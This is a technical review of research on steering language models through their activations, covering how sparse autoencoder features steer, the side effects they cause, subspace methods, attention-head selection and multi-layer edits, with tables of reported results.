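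The judge, GPT-4o-mini, makes some scoring errors. It gave a zero for the concept when a feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and again when a feature for ornithology made the model describe Walt Disney as a small brown bird. In a small trial, Danish students rated some texts more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favored particular methods. More seriously, the procedure did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B, so the good results so far come from one model.

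### Do sparser or more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Better training might also produce features that steer better. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, a 2024 blog post, reported that an SAE's sparsity correlated with the quality of edits made with it. The result comes from a single narrow task, in which a model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

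Wang and colleagues tested the idea more widely, with 90 SAEs of five designs on three models. The SAEs ranged from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from some examples and then predict which other passages would activate it. They scored steering with AxBench's method on 100 concepts per SAE.

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the features chosen by their own measure, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Interpretability scores are therefore of little use for choosing among SAEs to someone who already selects features by their effect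 on the output.

Before selection, the correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and close to zero or negative among those with 520 or more active features. These figures are rough because each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen thought this pattern might be relevant to AxBench's poor results, because AxBench had used less sparse SAEs. But when they compared sparse and less sparse SAEs directly, both steered about equally well.

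These findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues asked whether interpretability predicts how well equally sparse SAEs steer, and Jørgensen and Hansen asked whether sparse SAEs steer better than others. Interpretability could predict steering performance only among sparse SAEs, even if sparse SAEs steer no better on average. On present evidence, making an SAE sparser is not a reliable way to improve steering.

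### Steering with many features at once

A single feature may also be too narrow. SAEs often split a broad concept into several related features, so steering with one of them may capture only part of the concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steer with a hundred or more features together. They rank features by how differently each one responds to examples with and without the target behavior, then add up the decoder directions of the top features, weighted by their average activations.

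This procedure needs labelled examples, as difference-in-means does, but not feature descriptions. On the same examples, it did better than difference-in-means in five of six combinations of model and task, with all four ranking methods tested. On a sentiment task with Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 38% without steering, 45% with difference-in-means, and between 45% and 66% with SAE features, depending on the ranking method. Fluency on that task was lower with SAE features. Difference-in-means did slightly better in the sixth combination, a task on conflicting knowledge with Gemma-2-2B.

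The sum is still one fixed vector, so the edit remains constant. The SAE filters the difference between the two groups of examples, keeping the parts that belong to the selected features and dropping the rest. The dropped parts may include some of the accidental differences that contaminate ordinary difference-in-means vectors.

The rankings are far from perfect. Liu and colleagues built 32 sets of features, each combining the top 50 with another 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100, although with that many sets a few would probably do so by luck. Adding features whose directions lie close to those of top-ranked ones raised success rates by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. These neighboring features may be fragments of the same concept.

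### Labels and selection, or the method?

In Jørgensen and Hansen's concept ratings, prompting put the concept into the text much more reliably than steering did when they used random features and Neuronpedia's labels. Their selected features and new labels closed most of this gap, but prompting still had the higher total score. The total also counts fluency and instruction-following, so much of the remaining shortfall probably comes from what steering does to the rest of the text, which fits their description of feature steering as "controlled damage".

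If better labels and feature selection raised SAE steering from 0.17 to roughly the LoRA score on Gemma-2-9B, about 0.59, they closed just under half of the gap to prompting, which scored 1.07. This estimate probably gives labels and selection too much credit, since the topics also became easier and prompting improved on them too. Half or more of the gap therefore seems to come from the method itself, at least when it edits one feature at one layer.

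The gap between SAEs and ReFT-r1 is harder to break down by cause. An engineer usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it, whereas most of the improvements above come from starting with good features and testing only the concepts that fit them. AxBench's only search that started from the concept chose single features by how well they detected it, which did not improve steering. A fairer test would choose a feature for each of AxBench's 500 concepts by the feature's measured effect on the output, for example with gradients, and include every concept in the average. If the score stayed far below ReFT-r1's 0.543, that would mean the SAE lacks good single directions for many of the concepts people ask for.

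## Does steering one sparse autoencoder feature leave other concepts alone?

Steering a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature usually changes other concepts too, even if the feature is active on only one. In a test with artificial sentences, a typical feature's side effects added up to three or four times its effect on the target concept. The effects of two features were nearly additive in the same test, which suggests that a small amount of one feature could cancel the side effect of another. This works in theory, but there is little evidence so far that it works for many concepts at once.

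### Abortion and immigration in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that steering one feature could also affect other concepts. Moving the feature for anti-abortion views from a strength of −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering the immigration feature itself changed that share by only 3.9%. Steering a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%.

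The SAE may not be the cause of these side effects. People who oppose abortion are more likely to oppose immigration as well, so steering a model toward one view may also shift it toward the other. In a small comparison, Anthropic also tried to change the answers on both topics with prompts, which had similar side effects. Broad effects can also be useful. Steering with a neutrality feature or a multiple-perspectives feature tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the benchmark.

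Separating a faulty feature from a real association requires concepts that have nothing to do with each other.

### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar that sets four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They used about 382,000 sentences to train SAEs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and 1,007 for testing. They controlled how often two values, such as "positive" and "science", occurred together in the training sentences, and kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test sentences.

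They compared several types of SAE. A Top-K SAE keeps only the largest feature values on each token and sets the rest to zero. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proves that this design finds the correct steering vectors under certain assumptions. Ordinary SAEs may lack this guarantee.

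The features seemed specific when judged only by what activates them, because most helped to predict just one of the four concepts. But no single feature captured a whole concept. A linear probe usually improved little after about ten features, although with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that adding neighboring features can improve steering.

Mueller and colleagues then picked the most influential feature for each value, such as "past" or "science", and clamped it to five times its highest training value. Linear probes at the model's last layer measured how much each value changed. On unsteered sentences, these probes recognized their own concept well and did no better than chance on the others, so the probes themselves did not mix up the concepts. Two scores summarize the results:

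selectivity = change in the target ÷ sum of the changes in other concepts, when steering the target's feature

independence = change in a concept from its own feature ÷ sum of the changes in it from other concepts' features

All changes count as positive numbers. Other values of the same concept are left out, since making a sentence more positive has to make it less negative. A score of 1 means that the side effects together are as large as the intended effect, and there is no upper limit. The table gives averages for SAEs trained with a weak (0.1) or strong (0.9) correlation between two values:

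| SAE | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

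A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. For a sentiment feature, that sum covers eight of the four concepts' 11 values, so the average side effect is about half as large as the intended effect. The sum can also count one disturbance twice, since a shift from present to past changes both tense values. Some features were much more selective than average. The most selective one in Gemma scored 1.21, which means its average side effect was roughly a tenth of the intended effect.

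When the concepts were strongly correlated in the training sentences, seven of the twelve scores rose, two stayed the same and three fell by at most 0.05. The side effects therefore don't seem to come mainly from concepts happening to occur together in those sentences, which is a common problem with difference-in-means vectors. They could still come from overlapping directions, later layers, or associations the models learned in their original training. Sparse shift autoencoders had the best score in Pythia, but their theoretical guarantee gave them little or no advantage in Gemma.

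The test used sentences much simpler than ordinary text, and it measured effects with probes rather than by having readers judge the model's output. Clamping a feature to five times its maximum may also produce activations unlike any the probes were trained on. The test scored only SAE features, so it doesn't show whether a difference-in-means vector would disturb other concepts more or less.

### The effects of two features add up

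Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with a simple prediction:

effect of A and B together = effect of A alone + effect of B alone

The prediction explained almost all of the variation in the measured effects, with R² mostly between 0.98 and 1.00. The lowest values were 0.93 and 0.94, for ReLU SAEs in Gemma.

This additivity shows only that everything between the edit and the probe behaves almost linearly. They take it as a sign that the features act on separate parts of the activation space, but overlapping directions give the same result if a later layer measures a concept with a dot product. In the earlier example of three concepts in a plane, the directions a and b overlap, yet adding both changes every dot product by the sum of the separate changes.

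This result was inevitable for sparse shift autoencoders because they edit the last layer, where the probes are too, so there is no non-linear step between the edit and the measurement. The other SAEs edit the middle layer, which is followed by about three layers in Pythia-70M and about 13 in Gemma-2-2B. All the values below 1.00 come from Gemma, so its ReLU and Top-K results are the most informative.

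Even with an R² of 0.98, the typical error is about 14% of the spread in the measured effects. If large intended effects cause most of that spread, the error could be large relative to a small side effect.

### Cancelling a side effect

If effects add, one can remove a side effect by subtracting some of another feature. Suppose that one unit of feature A raises concept A by 2 and concept B by 1, while one unit of feature B raises only concept B, by 2:

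| Edit | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of feature A | +2 | +1 |
| One unit of feature B | 0 | +2 |
| One unit of feature A minus half a unit of feature B | +2 | 0 |

The last edit changes only concept A, and it is a fixed vector, the decoder direction of A minus half the decoder direction of B. If side effects add in this way, a better linear direction can remove them without a non-linear edit.

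The correction gets harder when two features have similar effects. Suppose one unit of feature A raises concept A by 2 and concept B by 1.8, while one unit of feature B raises them by 1.8 and 2. After adding one unit of feature A, subtracting 0.9 units of feature B cancels the effect on concept B but leaves an effect of only 0.38 on concept A. Restoring the effect on concept A to 2 requires adding 5.3 units of feature A and subtracting 4.7 units of feature B. Such a large edit magnifies any error in the assumed effects. If feature B actually raises concept B by 2.2 instead of 2, concept B falls by 0.95, almost half of the intended effect on concept A. In the easier example, the same error lowers concept B by only 0.1.

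The number of dimensions also limits how many side effects a steering vector can avoid, as it did with three concepts in a plane. Avoiding each side effect adds an equation that the vector must satisfy, so a vector with thousands of entries can avoid a few known side effects, but generally not side effects on all the other features of a large SAE.

### SAE-targeted steering

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, applied this idea to thousands of features. They steered Gemma-2-2B with a vector, let it continue a short prompt, and fed the resulting text back into the model to see which of 16,384 SAE features were active. They measured the vector's effect as the difference in feature activity between steered and unsteered text. The effects were sometimes surprising. For example, one feature is active on the name of a month after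 a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years.

They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear map to them:

predicted effects = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, M is a matrix with one column for each feature, and b is the part of the effect that is the same for every vector. To steer toward feature j, they used

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

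The column Mⱼ is the direction that should raise feature j the most. The vector Mb is the direction whose predicted effects most resemble b, so subtracting it counteracts the side effects common to all steering.

The test covered nine targets, such as weddings, London and anger. A language model rated how well each text fitted the target and how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages at the best steering strength for each target:

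| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| SAE decoder direction | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| SAE-targeted steering | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Exact inversion of the linear map | 0.12 | not reported |

SAE-targeted steering was the best method for seven of the nine targets in the smaller model. In the larger one, difference-in-means beat it on four targets. The largest gain was for London in Gemma-2-2B, where the score rose from 0.01 with the SAE's decoder direction to 0.54 with SAE-targeted steering. Some of the improvement may come from the subtracted vector Mb, which made the texts seem more coherent even when used alone. But it also filled them with proper nouns, which Chalnev and colleagues suspect the judge may have mistaken for coherence.

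This success is only weak evidence for cancellation, because the formula leaves out the side effects specific to each vector. The last row of the table is closer to a real test. Exact inversion computes the vector whose predicted effects are closest to raising one feature and leaving all the others unchanged, and it did no better than the plain decoder direction.

The inversion could have failed even if effects add. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the inversion tries to control about seven times as many features as there are numbers to adjust. It also magnifies errors in M, as in the example of two features with similar effects. A fairer test would measure a few side effects, cancel only those, and check them again on new prompts.

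### Where additivity breaks down

Small edits should add for a simple mathematical reason. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, writes the effect of adding a decoder direction d at strength α as

change in a later feature ≈ α × (gradient of that feature · d)

As long as the gradient stays the same, an edit's effect is proportional to its strength, and the effects of several edits add. Guo and colleagues point out that the gradient can change over a large edit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case, a toy model in which steering pushed an output below zero and a ReLU clipped it, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

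Effects on written text are less additive than effects on a probe. For example, Louapre's Eiffel Tower direction only began to work at a strength of about 5, so two edits of strength 4 would each do almost nothing alone but have a clear effect together. The additivity that Mueller and colleagues found therefore does not guarantee that a correction will work in the model's written answers.

A correction also has to fit every text, and the effects of two features can differ between texts even if they add perfectly within each one. In the simple example, subtracting half a unit of feature B is right only if feature A always raises concept B by 1. If feature A raises concept B by 2 in another text, half of the side effect remains. If it has no effect on concept B there, the correction lowers concept B by 1.

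Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much a feature's effect depends on the text. They removed the same feature from up to 64 contexts in which it was active and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. If the feature always does the same thing, these changes should all point in the same direction. They used three types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, and features that help the model recall which country a city is in:

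| SAE | Features with enough data | One shared direction | Several directions or other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Top-K | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

Most of the remaining features showed no clear pattern. Features that help with copying or following rules in the prompt were even less consistent, and only 3 of 239 had one shared direction. These features still clearly affect the model's performance. In a task where the model had to find a pair of trigger words in the prompt and give their label, removing nine Top-K features lowered its accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. The features are probably inconsistent because copying "apple" and copying "car" require different output tokens, even if the same feature supports both.

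This is another reason why the texts that activate a feature don't predict its effect, which also depends on how later layers process it in a particular context. The result may matter less for steering toward a concept. Removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" more likely in another. Both changes make the text less French, even though their directions differ. Hoang and colleagues compared the changes across the whole vocabulary, but cancellation only requires consistent effects on the few concepts to be protected.

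It may be easier to avoid features with bad side effects than to correct those effects. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and used measurements made before steering to predict how consistent a feature's effect would be and how many later features it would disturb. The predictions worked, but the best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2-small, it was how crowded a feature's decoder direction is, which is what one would expect if overlap causes the side effects. In Pythia-70M, the number of later features disturbed depended most on how the feature acts directly on the output tokens. When Duan used the predictions to select new features, the selected features had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer later features in GPT-2-small, but in each of the other models the selection clearly improved only one of these.

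Crowding also matters for the intended effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used crowding to predict how much steering a feature needs. The rank correlation reached 0.55 in absolute value in Gemma 2 models but was only 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B, so crowding is at most part of the explanation.

### Can an SAE reveal what a steering vector contains?

Measuring the side effects of thousands of vectors is expensive. A tempting shortcut is to run a steering vector through the SAE's encoder and read off which concepts it contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that this gives misleading results. They used a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The SAE assigned it almost the same top features as a vector of zeros:

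| Feature | Value for the steering vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |

The encoder is designed for complete activations, but a steering vector is the difference between two. Ordinary activations are strongly negative along the encoder direction of feature 4888, and the encoder adds a constant of about 86 to bring the feature's value close to zero. Subtracting one average activation from another removes that negative component, but the encoder still adds the constant. Making the steering vector longer doesn't help, because the negative component is still missing.

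SAE features also can't have negative values, but steering vectors often reduce a concept. Of the features active on examples with or without corrigibility, 51.2% were more active on those without it. The steering vector should contain a negative amount of these features, but the encoder outputs zero for them. The encoder can also activate an unrelated feature that points the opposite way. For example, the vector has a negative amount of feature 14004, which points in nearly the opposite direction to feature 3517 (cosine similarity −0.82). The encoder therefore activates feature 3517, even though it was rarely active on the examples.

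Mayne and colleagues suggest running the two groups of activations through the SAE separately and then subtracting the feature values. This way, the encoder receives only normal activations, and the differences can be negative.

These problems affect how to interpret a much larger test. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) checked whether the SAE feature for each of 950 concepts was among the top 20 features in that concept's steering vector. Across four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, it was there at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The vectors trained with gradients changed the model's behavior the most but were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

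Shukla treats this as a test of the linear representation hypothesis, but the features could be missing for other reasons. Feature labels are often wrong, and if the decomposition relies on the encoder, it would have the faults that Mayne and colleagues found. This could explain why formatting and syntax features dominated some of Shukla's decompositions. A vector can also make a model produce a concept without containing the feature that detects it. In Chalnev and colleagues' experiment, for example, the vector that made Gemma write years was the decoder direction of a feature for months.

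## Does it help to spread the intervention over layers, heads and dimensions?

"Distributed steering" has no settled meaning. Researchers use the term for edits that change several dimensions of one activation, several attention heads, several layers or several token positions, and some methods combine these. Such edits often score higher than a single vector at a single layer. But much of the gain comes from choosing the vector, its location and its strength more carefully, and it is less clear that editing more places helps.

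### Swapping a subspace between two inputs

A concept may occupy several dimensions, none of which lines up with the individual entries of the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a subspace by copying it from one input to another and checking whether the output changes as expected. It needs a base input, a source input, and a prediction of what the model should write if only the concept came from the source. The search then has four steps:

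1. Run the model on both inputs and record the activations h (base) and s (source) at one layer.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R, which expresses them in new coordinates.
3. Replace k of the coordinates of Rh with those of Rs. This is the interchange intervention.
4. Rotate the result back and let the model continue from it.

In symbols,

h′ = R⁻¹(M·Rs + (1 − M)·Rh)

where M is 1 for the k swapped coordinates and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts R, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the output matches the prediction as often as possible. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns k by giving each coordinate a weight that training gradually pushes to 0 or 1.

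Suppose the new axes are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The base activation (5, 0) has coordinates 3 and −4 on these axes, and the source (0, 5) has 4 and 3. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives 4 and −4, which is (5.6, 0.8) on the original axes. For a given source, the edit is affine in the base activation h, so DAS spreads the intervention over more dimensions without making it non-linear.

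Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used Boundless DAS to study how models choose pronouns. In one text, a technician goes by "they", then a customer goes by "she", and the model must refer to the technician again. It could use the technician's pronoun, repeat the most recent one, or use the stereotypical "he". The team trained a rotation for each of these mechanisms in six models. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, compared with one third for picking one of three pronouns at random.

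A rotation's high accuracy can come partly from the flexibility of the search. Choosing a 100-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space requires setting about 400,000 numbers, so the rotation may fit the format of its training texts. In Gemma-2-9B, the rotation for the most recent pronoun scored 0.99 on one set of texts and 0.00 on another, where a newly trained rotation reached 1.00. Trinley and colleagues take such differences as evidence that this mechanism has its own subspace, but a rotation fitted to the format of its training texts would produce them too.

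In a study of arithmetic, an intervention learned with Boundless DAS rarely transferred to new problems. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change the carry in addition problems. In 27 + 35, for example, the units column carries a 1, so removing only the carry should change the model's answer from 62 to 52. Dalton trained Boundless DAS on pairs of problems with opposite carries and tested it on 64 new pairs. It produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in an early version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and for eight pairs (12.5%) in the final version.

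This test was strict, since every digit had to be right. However, linear probes could read the carry from the activations, so the information was there. Dalton also copied whole activations from one problem to the other, at eight tokens just before the relevant calculation, and this never produced the predicted answer. A whole activation includes every subspace, so using too few dimensions can't be the only problem. Dalton suggests that the encoding may be distributed or non-linear, the layer or tokens may be wrong, the training may have been poor, or the model may not use carries in the assumed way.

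### Steering with a subspace

DAS needs a source input, which is inconvenient for steering. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) replaces the source's coordinates with learned ones:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R has only r rows, one for each dimension of the edited subspace, and Wh + b gives the new coordinates. LoReFT, which uses this formula, outscored ReFT-r1's single vectors on AxBench. This suggests that extra dimensions can help, but the two methods also differ in their training objectives.

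A subspace can also serve as a filter for a single vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* computes, for each concept, a matrix S that records how far its examples lie from the overall average in every direction. It then forms

A = S(target) − r × (average S of the other concepts)

and keeps the k directions in which A is largest. These are directions along which the target's examples spread out and those of other concepts mostly don't. The steering vector is the part of the target's mean difference that lies in this subspace, so the edit is still constant.

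On AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-9B, filtering the steering vector raised the score from 0.48 with difference-in-means to 0.84, compared with 1.03 for prompting. In a test with a planted confounder, where about 90% of the training examples came from one group of topics, the unfiltered vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the filtered vector still scored 0.543. The filter therefore helps by removing contamination, and its success doesn't show that the concept needs several dimensions.

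A conceptor is a softer filter that multiplies the activation's component along a direction by a factor between 0 and 1, rather than keeping or dropping it entirely. The factor is larger where the concept's examples vary more. With a factor of λ/(λ + 1), for instance, a direction with variance λ = 9 keeps 90% of its component and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. The edit is linear and can act on many dimensions. The paper on contrastive subspaces cites a 2026 study by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues that steers with conceptors, but doesn't include conceptors in its comparison.

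### When is one direction enough?

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a good single direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. They steered three models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.3 70B, toward 20 concepts such as apathy or a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking. For each concept, a search program tried up to 50 combinations of layer and strength, and a language model judged the results. Steering worked over a wide range of settings for some concepts, but for others it worked only in a narrow range that a benchmark with one fixed layer would easily miss.

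The agreement between activation differences at the end of the prompt helped predict which layer to steer. When the search was restricted to the 15 layers with the highest agreement, getting within 5% of the best result took an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7. Average final scores barely changed, but steering became noticeably worse in 8 of the 60 model-concept combinations.

Agreement can be low for two reasons. Different wordings of the contrast may give different directions for the same question, which better prompts could fix. Or the wordings may agree on each question, but on a direction that changes from one question to the next. Robertson and colleagues measure this second problem with a ratio they call granularity:

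granularity = average similarity within a question ÷ average similarity overall

Granularity is 2 if differences have a cosine similarity of 0.6 within a question but 0.3 overall. Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (correlation −0.46) and needed longer searches (correlation 0.44). For these concepts, one vector is a compromise between inputs that need different directions. The study did not try edits with more dimensions, so it doesn't show whether they would help.

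### Choosing attention heads by their causal effect

Each attention layer has many heads. Inference-time intervention (ITI), a widely used method, steers the heads whose outputs best separate examples that show a behavior from examples that don't. But a head can contain information about a behavior without influencing it.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, select heads by their effect on whole responses instead. They ask the model the same question twice, for example with instructions to answer in prose and in verse, and save both answers. They then run the prose prompt again, replace the output of one head with its output on the verse prompt, and compute

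effect = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

with both probabilities measured after the replacement. The heads with the largest average effect are the ones to steer. A gradient-based approximation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, and worked equally well.

The study tested three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters on inducing refusal, reducing sycophancy and switching to verse. For each task, it tried steering 12 different fractions of the attention heads and used 10 steering strengths. A response counted as a success only if it got the top rating for the concept, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all settings and three steering methods, the success rate was 0.40 with heads chosen by causal effect, 0.34 with heads chosen by probes and 0.27 with random heads.

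These averages include many poor settings, so they mostly show that causal selection works over a wider range of settings. The best results tell a different story. For refusal in Qwen-14B, with difference-in-means vectors, the best success rates and the strengths at which they occurred were:

| Share of heads steered | Chosen by causal effect | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.80 (α = 10) | 0.44 (α = 10) |
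| 5% | 0.90 (α = 6) | 0.68 (α = 10) |
| 10% | 0.88 (α = 6) | 0.94 (α = 8) |
| 50% | 0.88 (α = 2) | 0.90 (α = 2) |
| 100% | 0.94 (α = 1) | 0.94 (α = 1) |

Choosing which heads to steer helps when only a few are steered. With 10% or more of the heads, a random choice works as well if the strength is right. Greater strength can largely make up for fewer heads, and vice versa. Doubling the strength on all heads reduced the success rate from 0.94 to 0.06. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that steering all heads works equally well for some models and tasks, but suspect that selection would matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once.

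Success also depended on the test prompts. The figures above come from the same 50 prompts that supplied the steering vectors. On new datasets, success was 40–80% for refusal, 20–80% for verse and only 10–30% for sycophancy, which had been the easiest task on the original prompts.

### Steering queries and values

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much attention the first pays to the second, and the head outputs an average of the values weighted by attention. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, add difference-in-means vectors to the queries and values, which have different effects:

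- **Values:** The attention weights add up to 1, so adding v to every value adds exactly v to the head's output.
- **Queries:** The head pays more attention to tokens whose keys point in the direction of the added vector. If two tokens get equal attention and the edit raises the score of one by 1 relative to the other, the split becomes 73% to 27%.
- **Keys:** Adding the same vector to every key raises all of a token's scores equally, which leaves the attention weights unchanged.

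They also prove that steering the input of an attention layer with a difference-in-means vector is the same as steering all its queries and values with equal strength. Equal strength is a poor compromise, because queries could be steered three to eight times as strongly as values before the text deteriorated.

The test compared these edits with steering at other places in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For power-seeking and corrigibility, a language model rated from 1 to 4 how strongly each response showed the behavior. The test limited the strengths so that at most 3% of validation responses became incoherent.

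| Edit | Corrigibility, Llama | Corrigibility, Gemma | Power-seeking, Llama | Power-seeking, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 1.56 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| Residual stream | 2.78 | 2.45 | 2.49 | 2.57 |
| Attention input | 2.99 | 3.03 | 2.91 | 2.61 |
| Values | 2.93 | 3.17 | 2.98 | 2.57 |
| Queries and values | 3.49 | 3.61 | 3.11 | 2.70 |

Across all behaviors, one of the three versions of DISCO (queries, values or both) was best in 13 of 16 experiments, though counting the best of three versions favors DISCO somewhat. Steering values alone did about as well as steering the attention input, so most of the improvement in the table comes from setting a separate strength for the queries. The effects of the additional site and the additional tuning can't be separated here, because the site is useful only if it has its own strength.

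### Several attributes at once

Adding separate vectors to make a model truthful, unbiased and helpful at the same time can cause conflicts. For example, if a user asks how immigration has harmed the job market, the vector for helpfulness may make the model accept the premise, while the vector against bias may make it refuse to answer.

MAT-Steer, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, reduces such conflicts by steering different tokens by different amounts:

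h′ = h + g₁(h)v₁ + g₂(h)v₂ + …

A small classifier computes each gate g, a number between 0 and 1, from the token's activation. For example, the word "harmed" might get a strong push against bias, while "the" gets almost none. The edited activation is then rescaled to the original length of h. Training makes the edited activations of bad answers resemble those of good answers. It also penalizes gates that open on good answers, gates that open too often, and vectors that are not perpendicular to each other. Of these components, the one that keeps most gates closed had the largest effect.

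With Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a test of truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. On all three, it beat both fine-tuning and LITO, the strongest other steering method overall. Its requirement that steering vectors be perpendicular to one another is less convincing, because Garg and colleagues showed that a vector avoids side effects if it is perpendicular to the probes for other concepts, not to their steering vectors.

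Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, give each attribute a subspace instead of a vector. Their method first finds directions that the attributes share, then assigns each attribute its own perpendicular directions, with more of them for attributes whose activations vary in more ways. A small network decides how strongly to edit each dimension for a given activation. They also tested MAT-Steer and ITI on the same truthfulness benchmark, with very different results:

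| Method | Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Jiang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| ITI | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 49.7 |
| Multi-subspace steering | not tested | 56.3 |

In the MAT-Steer paper, MAT-Steer gained 12 points and ITI gained 3, while in the later paper they gained 4 and 9. The models differ, but each paper's own method did best, so differences in tuning are a plausible cause of the discrepancy. On bias, multi-subspace steering was only slightly more accurate than an older method that gives every attribute a subspace of the same size (0.645 ± 0.010, compared with 0.641).

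### Training several layers together

Edits at several layers can interfere with each other because each layer receives the output of the one before. Suppose that at two consecutive layers, the activations along some direction average 0 without a concept and 3 with it, and the second layer passes on what it receives unchanged. Fitting each layer separately would add 3 at both, which brings the average to 6 instead of 3. An older method, Linear-AcT, reduces this problem by fitting the layers in order and recomputing the activations after each edit.

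In *LinEAS* (2025), Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues instead train the edits at all layers together. They minimize the difference between the edited activations and the activations on examples of the desired behavior, summed over layers. Training can then fit the early edits to what later layers will do with them. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes tests on reducing toxic text and steering image generators.

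Joint training doesn't automatically make an intervention selective about which activations it changes. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* extended LinEAS with a learned strength for each activation, but nearly all the strengths were close to 1 after training. They became selective only when training also penalized changes to activations that should stay the same.

Editing several layers also does not always beat a good vector at one layer. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, a single filtered vector beat Linear-AcT in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The comparison did not include LinEAS.

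### More sites or more tuning?

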